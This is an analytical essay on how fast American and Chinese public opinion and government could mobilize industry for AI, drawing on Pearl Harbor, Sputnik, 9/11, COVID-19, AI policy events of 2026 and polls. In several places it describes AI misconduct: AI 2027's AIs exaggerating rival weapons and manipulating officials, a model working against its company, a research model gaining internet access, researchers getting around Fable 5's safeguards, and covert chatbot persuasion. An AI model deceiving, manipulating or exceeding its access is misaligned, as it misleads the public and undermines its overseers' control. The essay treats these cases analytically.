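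Pearl Harbor ended this division almost at once. Eleven days later, on December 18, the Senate voted 79–2 to widen the draft, according to Voteview's *77th Congress > Senate > Vote 98*. The government stopped civilian car production within about two months of the attack.

American support for arms spending came about 19 months before support for war and large civilian sacrifices. Most of the first robot factories in an AI mobilization would need only support for spending, which is easier to win. But in May 1940 Americans could follow the defeat of France in the newspapers, and 65 percent of those with an opinion expected a victorious Germany to attack the United States sooner or later. An AI system that performs well in a laboratory is much less convincing evidence of danger.

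### Sputnik, September 11 and COVID-19

Later shocks differed in how much harm people could see and whether they could blame an attacker.

| Shock | Visible harm | Attacker | How long broad agreement lasted | What the government built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | None | None, but a clear rival | About a year on new agencies and education, less on the cost of space | A space agency within a year, a large missile force within about five |
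| September 11, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 deaths in one day | Al-Qaeda | About a year, until the debate over Iraq | A federal airport screening force within about a year |
| COVID-19, early 2020 | Deaths and closures across the country | None | Weeks on restrictions, months on spending | Masks and ventilators within months, vaccines by December |

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is probably the closest comparison to a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Its launch suggested that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in a technology with military uses, although it hurt nobody. President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA in July 1958, nine months after the launch, and a law funding science education that September. He resisted a larger crash program because he did not believe the country was far behind.

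Many politicians disagreed with Eisenhower and warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Fear of a rival can therefore increase military spending even when the fear is mistaken. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, each country's AI exploits such fear by exaggerating the other country's weapons.

Three days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress approved $40 billion in emergency money and authorized military force with only one vote against. The new federal airport screening service grew very quickly, hiring tens of thousands of people in a year, but this mostly involved recruitment, training and buying finished equipment. Political agreement after the attacks did not speed up every kind of military production. The Pentagon did not make blast-resistant vehicles for Iraq its top purchasing priority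 until 2007.

Congress was similarly quick to spend money on COVID-19. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96–0 for a relief package of about $2 trillion, two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency. By mid-April, protesters in several states were demanding an end to business closures. Support for the vaccine program lasted longer, perhaps because the public had to do little until the doses arrived.

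In all three cases, as in 1940, Washington agreed more easily on spending than on sacrifice. These cases may exaggerate how readily a shock leads to action, since people remember them partly because the government did so much. A gradual harm, such as job losses spread over several years, might never produce a similar moment of agreement.

### How governments and companies reacted to AI in 2026

AI produced several smaller shocks in 2026.

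| Date in 2026 | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits access to its Mythos model | Company restriction |
| June 2 | Trump signs an order on advanced AI | Voluntary cooperation |
| June 12–30 | US export control on two Anthropic models | Government restriction |
| August to October | OpenAI twice pauses some of its work on new models | Company restriction |
| September | United States and China agree to an AI dialogue | Diplomacy |
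| October 4 | Trump announces the "Super Intelligence Force" | Coordination |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | Diplomacy |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | Company restriction |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI disclose cryptographic weaknesses | Warning |

The Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that could use it to secure their own software. Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

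Trump signed a new version on June 2. BGR describes it as scaled back, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett 2026) calls the two versions nearly identical. The order relies on voluntary cooperation and disclaims any authority to require licenses for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

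Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a compulsory power anyway, barring foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for trusted partners. The government acted after learning that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic and to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

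Washington issued a binding order three days after an AI product's release. It had probably never used export controls this way, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. This is good evidence that the government can make decisions about AI quickly, even without settled rules.

Trump's statements were less consistent. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That same month, his administration agreed to a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His most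 consistent concern has been China, which has led him both to negotiate with it and to reject rules that might slow American companies.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, is the nearest thing to a mobilization agency. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. The announcement set no production targets, and in this respect the task force resembles the advisory commission that Roosevelt revived in May 1940, which had no power over industry.

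The Shenzhen talks in November produced general statements. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither side announced inspections or limits on computing power. The talks are weak evidence that a deal would replace a race, but they show that both leaders were willing to discuss a deal while their countries competed.

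AI companies also slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The leaders of these companies were publicly asking for more time, even though their companies would benefit most from a government program to build computing power.

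On December 5, after telling the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to newer encryption, according to The Record. This could become the most visible AI shock so far, but it is too recent for polls to have measured its effect. Replacing encryption is also mostly software work, with some new equipment, so it wouldn't test whether the public supports building factories.

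### Orders to expand production

The main production orders came on April 20, 2026. Trump determined that transformers, transmission lines and other grid equipment were essential to national defense, and waived the usual requirements for supporting them under the Defense Production Act. AI data centers need this equipment, but *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026) does not mention AI. It relies on the energy emergency Trump declared in January 2025.

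The war with Iran may have made such orders easier to justify. One anonymous energy industry official told E&E News (*Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid*) that the administration was using the war to address electricity prices and reliability as companies built more data centers. If the official is right, a president who wants to expand industry for AI may not need the public to be alarmed about AI, because another emergency can justify the expansion.

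The April orders do not directly require companies to do anything, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* found that the government had not yet provided the necessary coordination, staff or money. Congress had given the Energy Department $375 million to strengthen the supply chain for transformers and grid components, but the department could probably use that money only for planning and other supporting work under the Defense Production Act. Trump had also issued orders for coal, gas and oil on the same day, and it was unclear which would take priority.

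Six months later, the Energy Department was using Defense Production Act money to get more out of the existing grid (Boudreau 2026, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*). An older infrastructure grant was running out, so some of this money may have replaced existing support rather than adding to it.

A week earlier, the government had issued an emergency order to prevent blackouts. The order let a grid operator direct large customers, which could include data centers, to use backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). When electricity was short, the government's quickest option was to limit AI companies' use of grid power.

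Comparing three days for a restriction with six months for a production program is not entirely fair, because a restriction needs one order and one company's compliance, while production needs money, suppliers and buildings. The shocks of 2026 also mostly involved hacking and loss of control, which more factories would do little to solve. Expanding American production would be a much more obvious response if China began making millions of capable robots.

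### Polls on AI and data centers

Polls from 2025 show little public enthusiasm for faster AI development. Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. A survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible.

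In a survey that year by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of Americans said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has an interest in that answer, but its result is similar to Gallup's.

Many people also do not expect the changes that AI companies expect. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 39 percent of American adults thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of the Anthropic employees who responded to a similar survey. A president who tried to mobilize before the public saw major effects would first have to convince people that the threat was real.

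Many Americans oppose having data centers built near them. In a 2025 poll by the energy news site Heatmap, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby and 42 percent said they would oppose it. In March 2026, Gallup found that about seven in ten opposed an AI data center in their area. The questions differed, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks. Robot factories might be more popular if they initially employed many people, as the zones in *AI 2027* do, but they would compete with households for electricity and eventually with workers for jobs.

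### How quickly could a consensus form?

Fear of China is the most plausible basis for a rapid consensus. AI Frontiers points out that if an automated economy doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, which could give it a decisive advantage in weapons. Politicians could explain that to voters without describing how AI works. Polls from 1940 suggest that people will pay for weapons when they believe a rival will attack them after winning elsewhere.

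Leaders of both parties already support some of the measures mobilization would require, such as faster permitting and extending the Defense Production Act. In May 1940, 93 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans approved of extra defense spending, so politicians took little risk in voting for it. Similar agreement on AI would be harder to reach while company leaders and the president disagree about how much to slow down. In November 2026, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability.

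AI could also help persuade people to support mobilization. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that spent eight weeks covertly arguing against users' views on an economic policy. It moved opinion by only about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. AI might therefore help a president who argues openly for mobilization more than one who tries to shift opinion in secret, but opponents could use it too.

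In *AI 2027*, the AI, Agent-5, mainly has to persuade officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their scenario would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This assumption is fairly modest, especially since the officials already fear losing to China.

The public would have good reasons to resist mobilization. People could blame AI companies for layoffs and then see the government give those companies land, electricity and exemptions from ordinary rules. The threat might also be more ambiguous than in 1940, when hardly anyone could argue that American aircraft factories were the source of the danger. If an American model escaped its developer's control, some politicians would call for building defenses faster, and others for shutting the models down.

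The United States could also seek a deal with China instead of mobilizing. Public support for arms grew in 1940 partly because negotiating with Hitler looked increasingly hopeless. In March 1940, before the attack on France, 58 percent of Americans who gave an opinion thought it was the right time for a peace conference. If China offered a credible agreement to limit AI, a president would find it harder to argue that the country had no choice but to race.

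A shock that people can see and blame on a rival could plausibly produce a quick consensus on spending, but it is much less likely to produce one on waiving local approvals, taking electricity from households or replacing workers. Without such a shock, present opinion favors restrictions.

### Acting without public support

The scenario "AI 2027" does not assume that the public wants a race with China. In July 2027, only 25 percent of Americans approve of OpenBrain, the fictional company leading US AI development, and 60 percent disapprove. The White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on beating China. In October, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's model may be working against the company. Afterward, 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and many members of Congress want to stop OpenBrain.

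In the race ending, China then offers major concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans support negotiating. The president refuses because the United States is winning. By the time the special economic zones open in 2028, the economic boom and Agent-5's management of the transition have made most people accept the changes.

A government can sustain a large program without majority support. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) found that for much of the 1960s, most Americans did not think the Apollo program was worth its cost. Congress still paid for it, although NASA's budget began to fall before the first moon landing. But Apollo did not threaten many people's jobs, and most of its construction was at a few sites where communities welcomed the work.

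Some mobilization measures need more political support than others. A president can order export controls, priority ratings and some permitting waivers without a vote, but needs Congress to approve most public money and zones like those in *AI 2027*. Private investment could replace much of the public money if AI companies were as rich as OpenBrain is in that scenario, but a factory would still need land, power lines and cooperative state officials.

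Local opposition can matter even when the federal government has strong legal powers. The Department of Homeland Security had waived dozens of laws for its border wall but dropped long stretches near Big Bend after protests. A government that needed hundreds of factory sites could put the first ones in places that wanted them. As it ran out of willing communities, it would have to pay more or overrule local opposition.

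Elections are another constraint. The main text of the race ending does not mention the presidential election due in November 2028, when the zones would be expanding. If most voters still wanted AI stopped, a candidate could promise to close the zones. Faster construction would reduce this risk, because a zone that already employed many people would be harder to close.

### China's leadership

A Chinese mobilization depends more on whether a small group of leaders believes the threat is real, because Xi Jinping does not need to win an election or persuade an independent legislature. That could make the decision faster, but recognition of the threat could be delayed if officials hesitate to report bad news. Doctors in Wuhan were warning about a new disease in December 2019, but the government did not publicly confirm that it spread between people until January 20, 2020. The government locked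 down the city three days later.

The Chinese public still has some influence. In late November 2022, protesters in several cities demanded an end to the government's strict COVID-19 controls, and the government abandoned most of them within about two weeks. The protests were probably not the only cause, since the virus was already spreading widely and the controls were expensive. Mass layoffs caused by robots could also worry the leadership, because they could lead to protests. Official youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then stopped publishing the figure for several months.

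The Chinese public may view AI more favorably than the American public does. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese sample overrepresented educated city residents, and some respondents may have been reluctant to criticize a technology the government promotes. Even so, Chinese leaders would probably face less public resistance to the first robot factories than American leaders would.

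China's leaders might still prefer a deal. China has much more manufacturing capacity than the United States but less computing power for advanced AI, so an agreement that slowed AI without restricting manufacturing would suit it. In *AI 2027*, China's leader asks for a pause when DeepCent is about three months behind, partly because he fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government and partly because his own researchers warn him about losing control of AI. He could also order more robots and drones while negotiating.
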